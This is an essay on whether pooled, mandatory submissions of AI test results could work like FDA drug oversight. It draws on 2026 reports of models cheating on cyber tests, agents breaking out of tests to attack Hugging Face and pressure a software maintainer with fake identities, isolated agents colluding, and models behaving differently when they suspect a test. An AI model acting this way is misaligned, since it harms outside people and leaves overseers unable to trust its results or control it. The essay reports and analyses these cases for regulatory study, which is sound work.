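AISI, the British institute, has found some of the same faults in models from several developers. It has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested, and every model it checked for cheating on security tests tried to cheat. But outsiders could have learned much of this from models already on the market. An October 2026 study is the best candidate for something learned by pooling information. It compared how often eight models from two developers attacked outsiders during simulated security tests. By then real attacks of this kind had already happened, including in AISI's own tests.

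### Trends across 30 systems

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of research on more than 30 systems. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9 percent of apprentice-level cyber tasks. Two years later, the best models completed half of them. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. In tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to more than 60 percent in the summer of 2025.

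These figures track the best models at each date, no matter who made them. A leading developer that ran similar tests on its own models would probably have seen much the same rise. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had also found that the length of tasks models can complete was growing quickly in many fields.

The results on safeguards depended more on comparing developers. AISI measured how long its experts needed to find a reliable way around the protections against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The earlier one took 10 minutes and the later one more than seven hours. AISI also found wide gaps between systems released at about the same time, and concluded that these gaps mostly reflected how much work each developer had put into its defences. A developer that saw only its own safeguards improve could therefore have mistaken the effect of its own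 work for an industry-wide trend.

More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. Capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI based this comparison on attacks from a public competition, so it did not need confidential access.

AISI did not name the models or companies, so readers cannot tell whose safeguards lasted only 10 minutes. Anonymity may make developers more willing to give AISI access, which matters when they can refuse to. It also spares the developer with the weakest safeguards public pressure to improve them. Some of AISI's other comparisons do name models, including its 2026 studies of how models cheat and attack outsiders during tests.

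### Cheating on security tests

A cheating model can make a test worthless. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited the test or its surroundings. In July 2026, AISI reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic after running each one 475 times on cyber tasks. It defined cheating as any shortcut that the rules banned or that went beyond the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the cheating rates as 14.1, 12.6 and 11.4 percent for OpenAI's three models, and 9.1 and 7.8 percent for Anthropic's two.

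Combining each developer's runs gives a cheating rate of about 12.7 percent for OpenAI and 8.4 percent for Anthropic. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large if the runs were independent, but many of them probably repeated the same tasks, which weakens the evidence. 茄子 (2026), writing for a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *最新安全评估报告* that AISI attributed cheating largely to developers' training techniques, and not just to how capable a model is.

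The security firm Dreadnode reached the basic finding without a government institute. It tested 22 models on 23 tasks (Kouremetis, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*). Under ordinary instructions, all but one model cheated, and 37.1 percent of the apparent successes involved cheating. Stricter instructions reduced cheating overall but increased it in four models.

The American institute, then called CAISI, had built a tool to search its own past tests for cheating. Kouremetis cites a figure of 0.3 percent on one set of tasks from NIST, the institute's parent agency. The three results can't be averaged because AISI counted attempts among all runs, while Dreadnode's figure of 37.1 percent covers only runs that seemed to succeed. The tasks and instructions also differed. The FDA had the same difficulty with antidepressant makers' counts of suicidal events.

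### Chinese models and joint tests

In July 2026, AISI and CAISSI jointly reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer, whereas anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The same month, AISI reported that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

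Besides showing who is ahead, the comparison helps defenders estimate how long they have to prepare. If AISI finds a dangerous cyber ability in a new closed model, an open-weight model may have it within about half a year, and users can easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

Outsiders could do most of this work, since they can download the open models and pay to use the closed ones. An institute's main advantage is that it can test closed models with their safeguards off, so that refusals do not lower their scores. It also has to put equal effort into elicitation for every model, meaning the prompts, tools and other work used to bring out what a model can do. According to the trends report, AISI once spent two weeks improving the software around a single model and raised its cyber score by nearly 10 percentage points. An institute that did this for American models but not Chinese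 ones would exaggerate the gap between them.

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. Late that year they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2025 a larger group of countries ran a joint exercise on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The institutes' international network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice.

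AISI says the wider exercises were mainly about how to test. This is useful groundwork, because results from different countries can only be combined if everyone measures the same thing. But AISI's summaries do not describe the larger group combining confidential results to find a shared danger.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each entered outside systems during security tests. The cases came to light within a few weeks of one another:

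- From 8 July, OpenAI's agents communicated without permission during a test, and some went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had noticed and stopped the break-in five days before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible, according to Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*.
- On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the attack. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from an American think tank, called it the first publicly known incident of its kind and predicted that there would be more.
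- On 28 July AISI discovered that models it was testing had acted against real people and organisations.
- By early August Anthropic had disclosed similar cases, and the press had reported one at Meta. Google's came later.

Each organisation learned of its own case, and the common pattern emerged as they disclosed them. Nobody appears to have found it by combining confidential files. AISI seems to have been the first government body to link the cases publicly, on 4 August. Its *Incident Report* described its own case, together with those at OpenAI and Anthropic, as a "shift in the risk landscape". Until then, the main concern had been people misusing models that were already public. These cases showed that agents could also do harm while developers or testers were still studying them. Any careful newspaper reader could have made the same connection, so it doesn't count as pooled knowledge.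 CAISSI may have made it privately, but it had stopped publishing reports by then.

AISI had an earlier warning from its own work comparing developers. In one run from the cheating study, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a solution, tried to reach internet services outside AISI's systems and set off a security alert, as 茄子 reported. AISI tightened its security afterwards but still allowed internet access in some cyber tests. Its own incident began four days after it published the study. AISI later admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

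The incident occurred during 122 runs of one cyber challenge with seven models. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their combined 44 runs. These rates should be treated with some caution because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

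### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR, a private body, has published a closer look at the Hugging Face attack than any government has. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's premises with access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed more at learning how the test's automated scorer worked than at stealing answers.

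OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It excluded earlier incidents during training and a later breach of its own infrastructure, and it could remove any non-public information from the report. METR reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR accepted no fee, but it did accept about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. FDA reviewers have less reason to worry about this because companies have to submit their data.

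METR studied only one developer's agents, but the incident it reported resembles AISI's in two ways. In both, some agents faced tasks that were impossible or seemed so because of a setup error, and agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to help one another. These similarities suggest that impossible tasks are a risk regardless of who made the model, though AISI notes that some of its agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

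Anthropic's own four cases point to another shared cause. A single outside partner had built the tests in all of them, and a configuration error had connected the models to the internet when their instructions said they were in a simulation. Anthropic then used Claude to search 9.2 million transcripts for similar cases and found none as serious. An outside institute could not have done this without Anthropic's records. But if the same partner had also tested other developers' models, an institute with every developer's incident reports would have been well placed to notice the shared cause.

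### Eight models in simulated attacks

AISI then investigated whether the behaviour was unique to Mythos 5. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, first simulated the moment before the attack on the software project. They edited the model's progress notes to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

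Yet when the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in this experiment, from both developers, often attacked in situations where they gave that answer, so the researchers would have missed the problem if they had only asked the models questions.

The researchers then gave eight models 100 simulated cyber challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

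| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

A low rate does not always mean that a model is safe. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, but the reasons it wrote down were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Anthropic's newer models more often stopped because an attack would be harmful or outside the task. But they also more often suspected that they were in a test of their behaviour, and they might act differently without that suspicion.

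The high rate for GPT-6 Astra is uncertain for a different reason. In 89 percent of its runs, its reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated, so it might be more careful with real targets. These errors could skew the rates for a whole group of models in the same direction, so running more simulations would not remove them.

### Which findings needed special access?

Järviniemi and colleagues could read the models' full written reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity. Anthropic and OpenAI could each have run the same experiments on their own models, but neither would normally have had this access to the other's. Neither could therefore have made the full comparison, including why each model held back. This is the strongest evidence for pooling knowledge among the institutes' published findings. But it covers only two developers and doesn't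 show whether Google's and Meta's models have the same tendency.

Even with this access, AISI could not establish the cause. The researchers suspected that training had rewarded models too strongly for completing tasks, but they lacked the information about training needed to check this.

| Finding | Models compared | Did AISI name them? | Could outsiders have found it using public models? |
|---|---|---|---|
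| AI abilities are rising quickly | More than 30 systems in the research as a whole | No | Largely |
| Safeguards vary widely between developers | Not stated for every test | No | Partly, though AISI had some models before release or with different safeguards |
| Models cheat on cyber tests | Five | Yes | Yes, as Kouremetis showed with 22 models |
| Chinese open-weight models lag by months | Two Chinese models and earlier closed models | Yes, the Chinese ones | Largely, if refusals did not distort the closed models' scores |
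| Models from two developers attack outsiders in simulated tests | Eight | Yes | Only the attack rates, and only for released models whose filters did not interfere |

Other work also needed developers' cooperation. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models, one of them unreleased, for sabotage of safety research and confirmed no cases. In July 2026, AISI described early lessons from attacking leading AI companies' internal monitoring systems. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported signs from pre-release tests that models were becoming harder to oversee.

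### What would a class of AI models be?

A class-wide requirement makes sense only if the products in the class are likely to share a danger. There is good reason to expect this of the most advanced AI models, because their developers use similar architectures, train on overlapping text, and then reward models for completing tasks. If rewarding task completion teaches a model to ignore limits that stand in its way, the same fault could appear in every developer's products.

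AISI's results also give reasons for doubt. Developers differ in how much they invest in safeguards, and details of training appear to affect how often models cheat. In the simulated attacks, attack rates ranged from 0 to 60 percent, but the average was about 14 percent for Anthropic's five models and 13 percent for OpenAI's three. A regulator could therefore have learned almost nothing about a model's risk from knowing who made it.

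The earlier formulas for pooled results apply here too. Across all eight models, the average rate was about 13.5 percent, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. If each rate came from 100 independent runs, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 3 points, so nearly all the variation would reflect real differences in how the models behaved in the simulation. The average is therefore a poor guide to the next model, and a regulator would have to test that model directly.

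Grouping models by capability works little better. Among OpenAI's models, the attack rate rose with capability, from 0 to 7 to 32 percent. Anthropic's rate rose from 8 percent for Opus 4.8 to 60 percent for Mythos 5, then fell to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. Evidence about an AI class may go out of date much faster than evidence about a drug class, because a developer can change a model's behaviour within months, while a drug's molecule stays the same for as long as it is on sale.

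Defining the class by how people use the models may be more useful. The incidents mostly involved agents that were working on hard security tasks, with some route to the internet and without their usual filters. It would be reasonable to require containment and live monitoring for any developer's agents under those conditions, including agents that have behaved well so far. The FDA did something similar for heart-rhythm risk when it asked for tests of nearly all new drugs, not just allergy drugs.

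AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

### Did a common duty follow?

AISI followed up on the earlier incidents by testing another developer's model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for the same behaviour before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported more attack activity than with OpenAI's previous models.

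In October AISI advised AI developers on the technical practices it considered most urgent and offered to work with them on developing these further. The American task force demanded incident reports that month, but no new law accompanied the demand. By early December no government appears to have responded to the incidents by legally requiring every developer to test for this behaviour. The FDA took 17 months to go from GlaxoSmithKline's figures on paroxetine to a boxed warning for all antidepressants, so four months is not long by its standards. But the FDA had the power to order that warning once it was convinced, and AISI has no such power over developers.

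## What would mandatory, standardised submissions add?

AISI could not establish why models attacked outsiders in its simulations, because it lacked information about how the models were trained. A duty to submit records would fill gaps like this one and let a public body see tests that developers ran but never published. Such a duty would help with pooling only if developers recorded their tests in compatible ways. The FDA requires drug companies to submit records and has common formats for them. The European Union can now compel AI developers to provide some of this evidence. American law can compel much less, and common formats for AI testing exist mainly as voluntary guidance.

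### How the FDA gets data it can combine

Under 21 CFR 314.50, a company applying to sell a drug must send the FDA its controlled trials of the drug, any other information relevant to safety, and a summary combining all the safety findings. The company cannot leave out a trial because it went badly. It must also supply data on individual patients and the complete case record of anyone who died during a trial or left it because of a side effect.

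Individual records let a reviewer answer questions that the company didn't ask when it calculated its totals. Suppose a company reports that 8 of 400 patients on its drug had a suicidal event, compared with 4 of 400 on placebo. A reviewer can add these totals to another company's, but cannot tell whether the eight were teenagers or took the highest dose. With a row of data for each patient, the reviewer can check such details across every company's old trials.

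Two sets of standards make it easier to pool data across companies. The electronic common technical document gives every application the same five parts: regional paperwork, summaries, manufacturing, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical trials. The FDA has required it for new drug applications since May 2017. The trial data follow standards from CDISC, a non-profit organisation. Every company's table of side effects has the same columns for the patient, the event, its date and whether it was serious, so a reviewer can run one program on ten companies' trials instead of writing ten. The reviewer can also trace each published figure back to the data on individual patients. The FDA requires these formats for trials that began after 17 December 2016, and can refuse to review an application that does not use them.

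The agency also learns of some dangers long before a company submits its application. During trials, the company must report any suspected reaction that is serious and unexpected within 15 days, or within seven if it was fatal or life-threatening.

A common format does not ensure that companies mean the same thing by the same word, or that their entries are correct. In 2004, outside experts had to sort by hand the suicidal events that antidepressant makers had reported, and standard columns would have saved them little of that work.

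### What testers learn from the model itself

Mandatory submissions would be a poor substitute for giving AI institutes the models themselves, which lets testers run new experiments. A drug reviewer who wonders whether a lower dose would be safer has to ask the company for another trial, which may take years. AISI's researchers could change one detail of a simulated attack and run the model again.

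Testers can learn little about a model's history from the finished version. Suppose a developer finds that its new model cheats on tests and retrains it until the cheating stops. Testers who receive only the final version will see no cheating, but they cannot tell whether the retraining removed the tendency or only taught the model to avoid the kind of cheating the developer looked for. The abandoned version, the developer's test logs and a record of the retraining would help them decide. If two other developers had already tried the same repair and seen the cheating return, a body with all three developers' files could warn this one.

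*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders now get such material through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can strongly influence what assessors examine, when, and what they publish. Most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, which seldom reveal whether a company "softened or withheld" its bad results.

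### Two scores on the same test

Suppose developers A and B each run the same test of 100 hacking tasks. A reports that its model completed 30 percent of them, and B reports 45 percent. If chance were the only source of error in these scores, B's true lead would be between 2 and 28 points, with 95 percent confidence, but the developers also ran the test differently.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
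|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 30% | 45% |
| Attempts at each task | One | Three, with success if any of them works |
| Time limit for each attempt | One hour | Four hours |
| Tools | Command line | Command line, debugger and web search |

The number of attempts could explain the whole gap. If every task is equally hard for B's model and its attempts are independent, its chance of success in a single attempt, p, follows from its score:

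1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.45, so p ≈ 0.18

On this assumption, B's model is the weaker one. At the other extreme, B's model might solve the same 45 tasks on every attempt and never solve the rest, in which case its single-attempt score would also be 45 percent. Its true single-attempt score must lie between 18 and 45 percent. A's 30 percent is inside that range, so the reported scores are not enough to tell which model is better at hacking.

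The time limits and tools add further doubt. If A's model was still working on 20 of its 70 failed tasks when the hour ended, more time could have raised its score to as much as 50 percent. Web search might have helped B's model solve the tasks properly, or it might have let the model look up the answers.

Before comparing the two scores, a regulator would need to know:

- which version of the test and of the model each developer used
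- whether the model's safeguards were on
- which tools it had, and whether it could reach the internet
- how many attempts it made, and how the developer combined them into one score
- how much time and computing power it could spend on each task
- who or what graded the answers, and whether people checked an automatic grader's work
- whether the developer had refined its prompts on the same tasks that it used for the final score
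- whether anyone searched the logs for cheating, or for signs that the model knew it was in a test.

Most of these points appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026. The network is a group of government bodies with ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union. Its guidance separates scoring, which should always be the same for every model, from the way testers run the model. Identical prompts are fair for comparing how models respond to those prompts. But if testers want to find out what each model can do at its best, a prompt that suits A's model and confuses B's will lead them to underrate B's.

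A developer that tailors its prompts until the score rises may be fitting them to those particular tasks. The network recommends refining prompts on 70 to 80 percent of the tasks and keeping the rest for the final score. In the example of 100 tasks, that would leave about 25 for scoring, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 15 points. A fair test of this kind therefore needs far more than 100 tasks.

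The network also recommends keeping full logs, which are the closest AI equivalent of patient-level data. If B submitted a record of every attempt, a regulator could count only the first attempt at each task and compare that figure with A's. It could also ignore anything B's model did after the first hour, although a model given four hours may use its first hour differently from a model given only one. The regulator could not tell from the logs how B's model would have done without web search. Someone would have to run the model again to find out, so the regulator would need both the records and access to the model.

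Better statistics can help account for random variation in scores, but not for differences in how developers run their tests. CAISI published a method for estimating the uncertainty in benchmark scores and demonstrated it on 22 models. Such a method can estimate how much a score might change if the developer repeated its test with similar tasks, but it can't be used to detect that another developer allowed three attempts.

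The guidance also leaves out much of what governments most need to compare. It deals mainly with questions that a computer can grade. It does not cover attempts to break safeguards or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and it leaves the special difficulties of testing agents to other documents. The attacks of 2026 mostly involved areas that the guidance does not cover.

### When some developers stay out

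Even comparable scores mislead if developers choose whether to submit them. Suppose six developers run the same test in the same way but submit only scores below 45 percent. The next year, every model improves by 10 points.

| | All six scores (%) | True average | Average of submitted scores | Highest submitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 35% | 25% | 40% |
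| Second year | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 45% | 30% | 40% |

The regulator sees an average that is too low and rising half as fast as the true one. The most dangerous model's score has risen from 60 to 70 percent, but the highest score in the files has not changed. Recruiting more developers would not fix this if they followed the same rule.

Simply knowing which developers were missing would help a regulator. In the first year, a regulator that knew of two absent developers could calculate that the true average lay between 17 percent, if both would have scored zero, and 50 percent, if both would have scored 100. That range is wide, but the regulator would also know which developers to ask for results. Requiring developers to declare every test before running it would therefore be useful even if they did not have to share the results.

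METR met this problem with individual programmers rather than companies. It was measuring how much AI speeds up programmers by having them do some tasks with AI and some without. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported that more and more programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who benefit most from AI are the most likely to refuse, the study will underestimate AI's effect. The researchers judged the new data unreliable and began redesigning the experiment.

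### NIST's draft on measuring uplift

For many dangers, the important question is how much a model helps a person. Researchers call this help uplift, and usually measure it by randomly giving some participants access to AI and others none. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments by 22 February on a first public draft of guidance on such studies. "SI" stands for super intelligence.

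Uplift studies need common methods. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. Some studies gave the comparison group only an internet search, while others gave it human experts or other software. If people complete 40 percent of a task with a new model, 35 percent with last year's model and 20 percent with a search engine, the new model's uplift is 5 percentage points over last year's model and 20 over the search engine.

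The experts described other difficulties that drug trials rarely face. A developer may update the model during a study without telling anyone. Participants who are supposed to work without AI can easily use it in secret, whereas patients on placebo can seldom obtain an experimental drug. The results also depend on participants' skill at using AI, which is growing. One expert complained that developers often did not report whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

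Pooling could be especially valuable here because the studies are small. The median study that the experts discussed had 110 participants. If half of them used AI and it raised their success rate from 20 to 30 percent, a study of that size would detect the difference only about 23 percent of the time. Four such studies combined would detect it about 68 percent of the time if they used the same tasks and comparison groups and the models gave equal help. The experts suggested shared libraries of tasks, standard comparison groups and fixed versions of each model. Researchers can also borrow reporting standards from medicine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites standards that medical researchers had already extended to trials involving AI.

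NIST is a sensible body to bring these ideas together because its testing centre works with several developers. The draft continues work that NIST began in January with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which it announced guidance on machine-graded tests and promised further voluntary guidelines for other kinds of test. The draft also fits the administration's AI Action Plan, which, according to slides by NIST (2026), calls for efforts to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks.

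The final version will help pooling most if it gets developers to use the same comparison groups and to report enough detail for others to combine their studies. But NIST cannot make anyone follow it or submit results. CDISC's standards were also voluntary until the FDA made them compulsory, but no American agency has that power over AI developers.

### What can governments compel now?

The European Union has the broadest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model and to give these records to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date methods, and assess and reduce any large-scale risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

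These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can also restrict a model's sale, order its withdrawal, or fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In principle, the Commission could therefore ask every major developer for the same logs and rerun the tests that differed.

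A code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, brings the system closer to drug regulation. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models by the time it goes on sale, without waiting for a request. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have both internal validity (the results are sound within the test) and external validity (they hold outside it). But the code does not prescribe a single set of tests or data format, so two developers could both comply and still send scores that can't be compared.

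The Commission's first cases may show how far its powers extend. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption prevents the Commission from regulating such testing. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it does not apply when an agent attacks a real company. If the lawyers are right, though, the Commission would have the least power while models are still in development, which is when a warning would be most useful.

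In the United States, the main duties come from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both require public reporting of safety evaluations, Paskov and colleagues observe. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment before releasing a new frontier model and say how far outside evaluators took part. It can black out trade secrets. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

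Those summaries could be useful for pooling because one office receives them from several competitors, and they concern models that the public may never see. But they are only summaries, each developer chooses its own methods, and SB 53 gives the office no power to demand a model and check the summary against it. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, resembles California's but also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to assess large developers and publish yearly reports. That office could at least point out where developers' methods differ.

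The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand evidence from AI companies. It can also order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, asking how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. Because the orders asked several competitors the same questions, they are the closest American regulators have come to a compulsory pooled submission on AI safety.

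The FTC's 2026 demands are less suitable for pooling. In October, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Investigators may find important internal records this way, but because they are looking for possible violations, they have no particular reason to collect the routine results that a fair comparison would need.

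### Approval before training and release

Some proposals would make AI developers seek approval, as drug companies must. *Certified Safe* bases its version on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Developers would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. They would have to describe the model, estimate how its abilities would develop during training, and prove that agreed safety and security measures were in place.

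During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would propose an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would set conditions for its use.

Mandatory, standardised submissions would give institutes the training history they now lack, in a form they could pool. If five developers had each predicted their model's hacking ability and all five had guessed too low, the regulator would have evidence that such forecasts tend to be too low, which no single developer could be sure of from its own result.

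*Certified Safe* acknowledges five difficulties with its proposal. A developer might use a model internally without approval. The regulator might be unable to write a complete list of requirements, or to find a reliable experiment for each. A threshold based on computing power might include safe models. And the process might slow American developers down. The lack of reliable experiments is the most serious difficulty for now, because a licence that depends on a bad test gives false assurance. The paper recommends improving evaluation methods first.

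The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers, funded by fees that companies choose to pay. Developers could then no longer pick a lenient auditor. But if each auditor examined a different developer, their findings would still be scattered. The clearinghouse would have to collect the results in a common format before anyone could pool them.

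Whoever receives the records also needs to know they are genuine. The FDA can inspect the hospitals where a trial took place and compare their files with the company's. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits. Auditors at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the developer, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

### The case against compulsion

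Mandatory submissions would cost money and take time from skilled people, some of whom would otherwise be making models safer. The burden would fall on few companies, since only a handful can afford to train the most advanced models, and SB 53 already exempts smaller developers from its heaviest duties. Recording tests in a standard format from the start should cost much less than converting old logs later. Running extra tests would cost more than filling in the forms.

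A more serious worry is that the law would fix standards too early. Models can improve until they all score near the top of a test, which then no longer distinguishes between them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that automatic grading favours whatever a machine can easily score, even if something else matters more. If such a test became compulsory, developers would have a strong incentive to train their models for it.

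Keeping the questions secret makes that harder. In July 2026, NIST began a programme that scores models on unseen data (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). It started with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). A regulator could also standardise the format of the records and let the tests change. CDISC's formats, for example, specify how a company records a side effect, but not which trials it runs. A few common tests would still be necessary, because a shared format alone would not make the results comparable.

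Mandatory submission could also make developers less candid. If a company must hand over every internal test, its staff may run fewer tests, or discuss bad results without writing them down. Drug law limits this problem because a company cannot sell a new drug without running trials. A law that required AI developers to disclose tests but not to run them would favour developers that test least over those that test most. Any duty to submit results should therefore come with a minimum set of tests. It would also encourage candour if the government used submissions mainly to learn and punished concealment more heavily than bad results.

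The hardest objection concerns security. A complete collection of developers' test records would include methods for defeating safeguards and, in some cases, working instructions for an attack that a model had produced. A thief could get all of it by breaking into one place. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material at the developer's premises, or having AI summarise it for them. A regulator could do something similar by collecting the score and settings for every attempt and leaving the dangerous transcripts with the developer. It would then have to send someone to the developer whenever it wanted to check how a grader had scored one of those transcripts.

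## Could AI be monitored after release as the FDA monitors drugs?

Tests done before release cannot show how often a model does harm once millions of people use it. Drug trials have the same limitation, so the FDA also monitors drugs after approval, partly through Sentinel, a system that sends the same question to many health insurers and combines their answers. A regulator could question AI developers in a similar way, and some of what it would need already exists. The biggest difference is that Sentinel's records belong to insurers and hospitals, which don't make the drugs, while most records of AI use belong to the developers the regulator would be monitoring.

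### Reports of side effects

The FDA's older method relies on doctors, pharmacists, lawyers and patients to tell the agency, mostly voluntarily, when they suspect that a drug has hurt someone. A manufacturer that receives such a report must pass it on, as *Postmarketing safety surveillance data reveals antidepressant effects of botulinum toxin* explains. The 15-day deadline for severe and unexpected events also applies to these reports, according to *Discrepancies in regulations in post-marketing safety surveillance of drug-device combination products*.

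These reports can reveal a danger that nobody had thought of, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. The FDA cannot tell from them how many people took the drug or how many cases went unreported. Suppose two drugs each have a million users and harm one in 1,000 of them. Doctors report 10 percent of the cases for the newer drug, which has been in the news, and 2 percent for the older one. The FDA receives 100 reports about the newer drug and 20 about the older one, so the newer drug looks five times as dangerous even though the two are equally safe.

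In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform for adverse event reports on all the products it regulates, because its earlier systems were "outdated and fragmented" (Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Launches Unified Adverse Event Monitoring System to Enhance Transparency and Efficiency* (2026)). The agency expected to finish moving to the platform by the end of May, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA Consolidates Systems Into One Cohesive Adverse Event Monitoring Tool*. Reports will be easier to search, but the platform cannot supply the cases that nobody reported or the number of people using each product.

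### How a Sentinel query works

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to look actively for harm from drugs instead of waiting for reports. The same law let the agency order label changes and new studies. It required the FDA to work with public, academic and private organizations to gain access to scattered health data and develop reliable ways to analyze them. The resulting system had to cover at least 100 million patients.

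Insurers were an obvious source, because they record which prescriptions a patient filled and which diagnoses doctors later billed for. Sentinel leaves these records where they are. Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* and the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describe the process:

1. Each insurer or hospital system converts its records into a common data model, a shared format that lets one query run on records held by many organisations. It removes or masks details that directly identify patients.
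2. It then runs a program that checks the data for more than 900 possible problems, such as missing values. Staff at the operations centre look for unexplained changes since the last update.
3. The FDA turns its question into exact definitions: who counts as a new user of the drug, which billing codes count as the harm, and how long to follow each patient.
4. The centre sends a program containing those definitions to the organisations, which run it on their own computers.
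5. The organisations return summary results without names, and the centre combines them.

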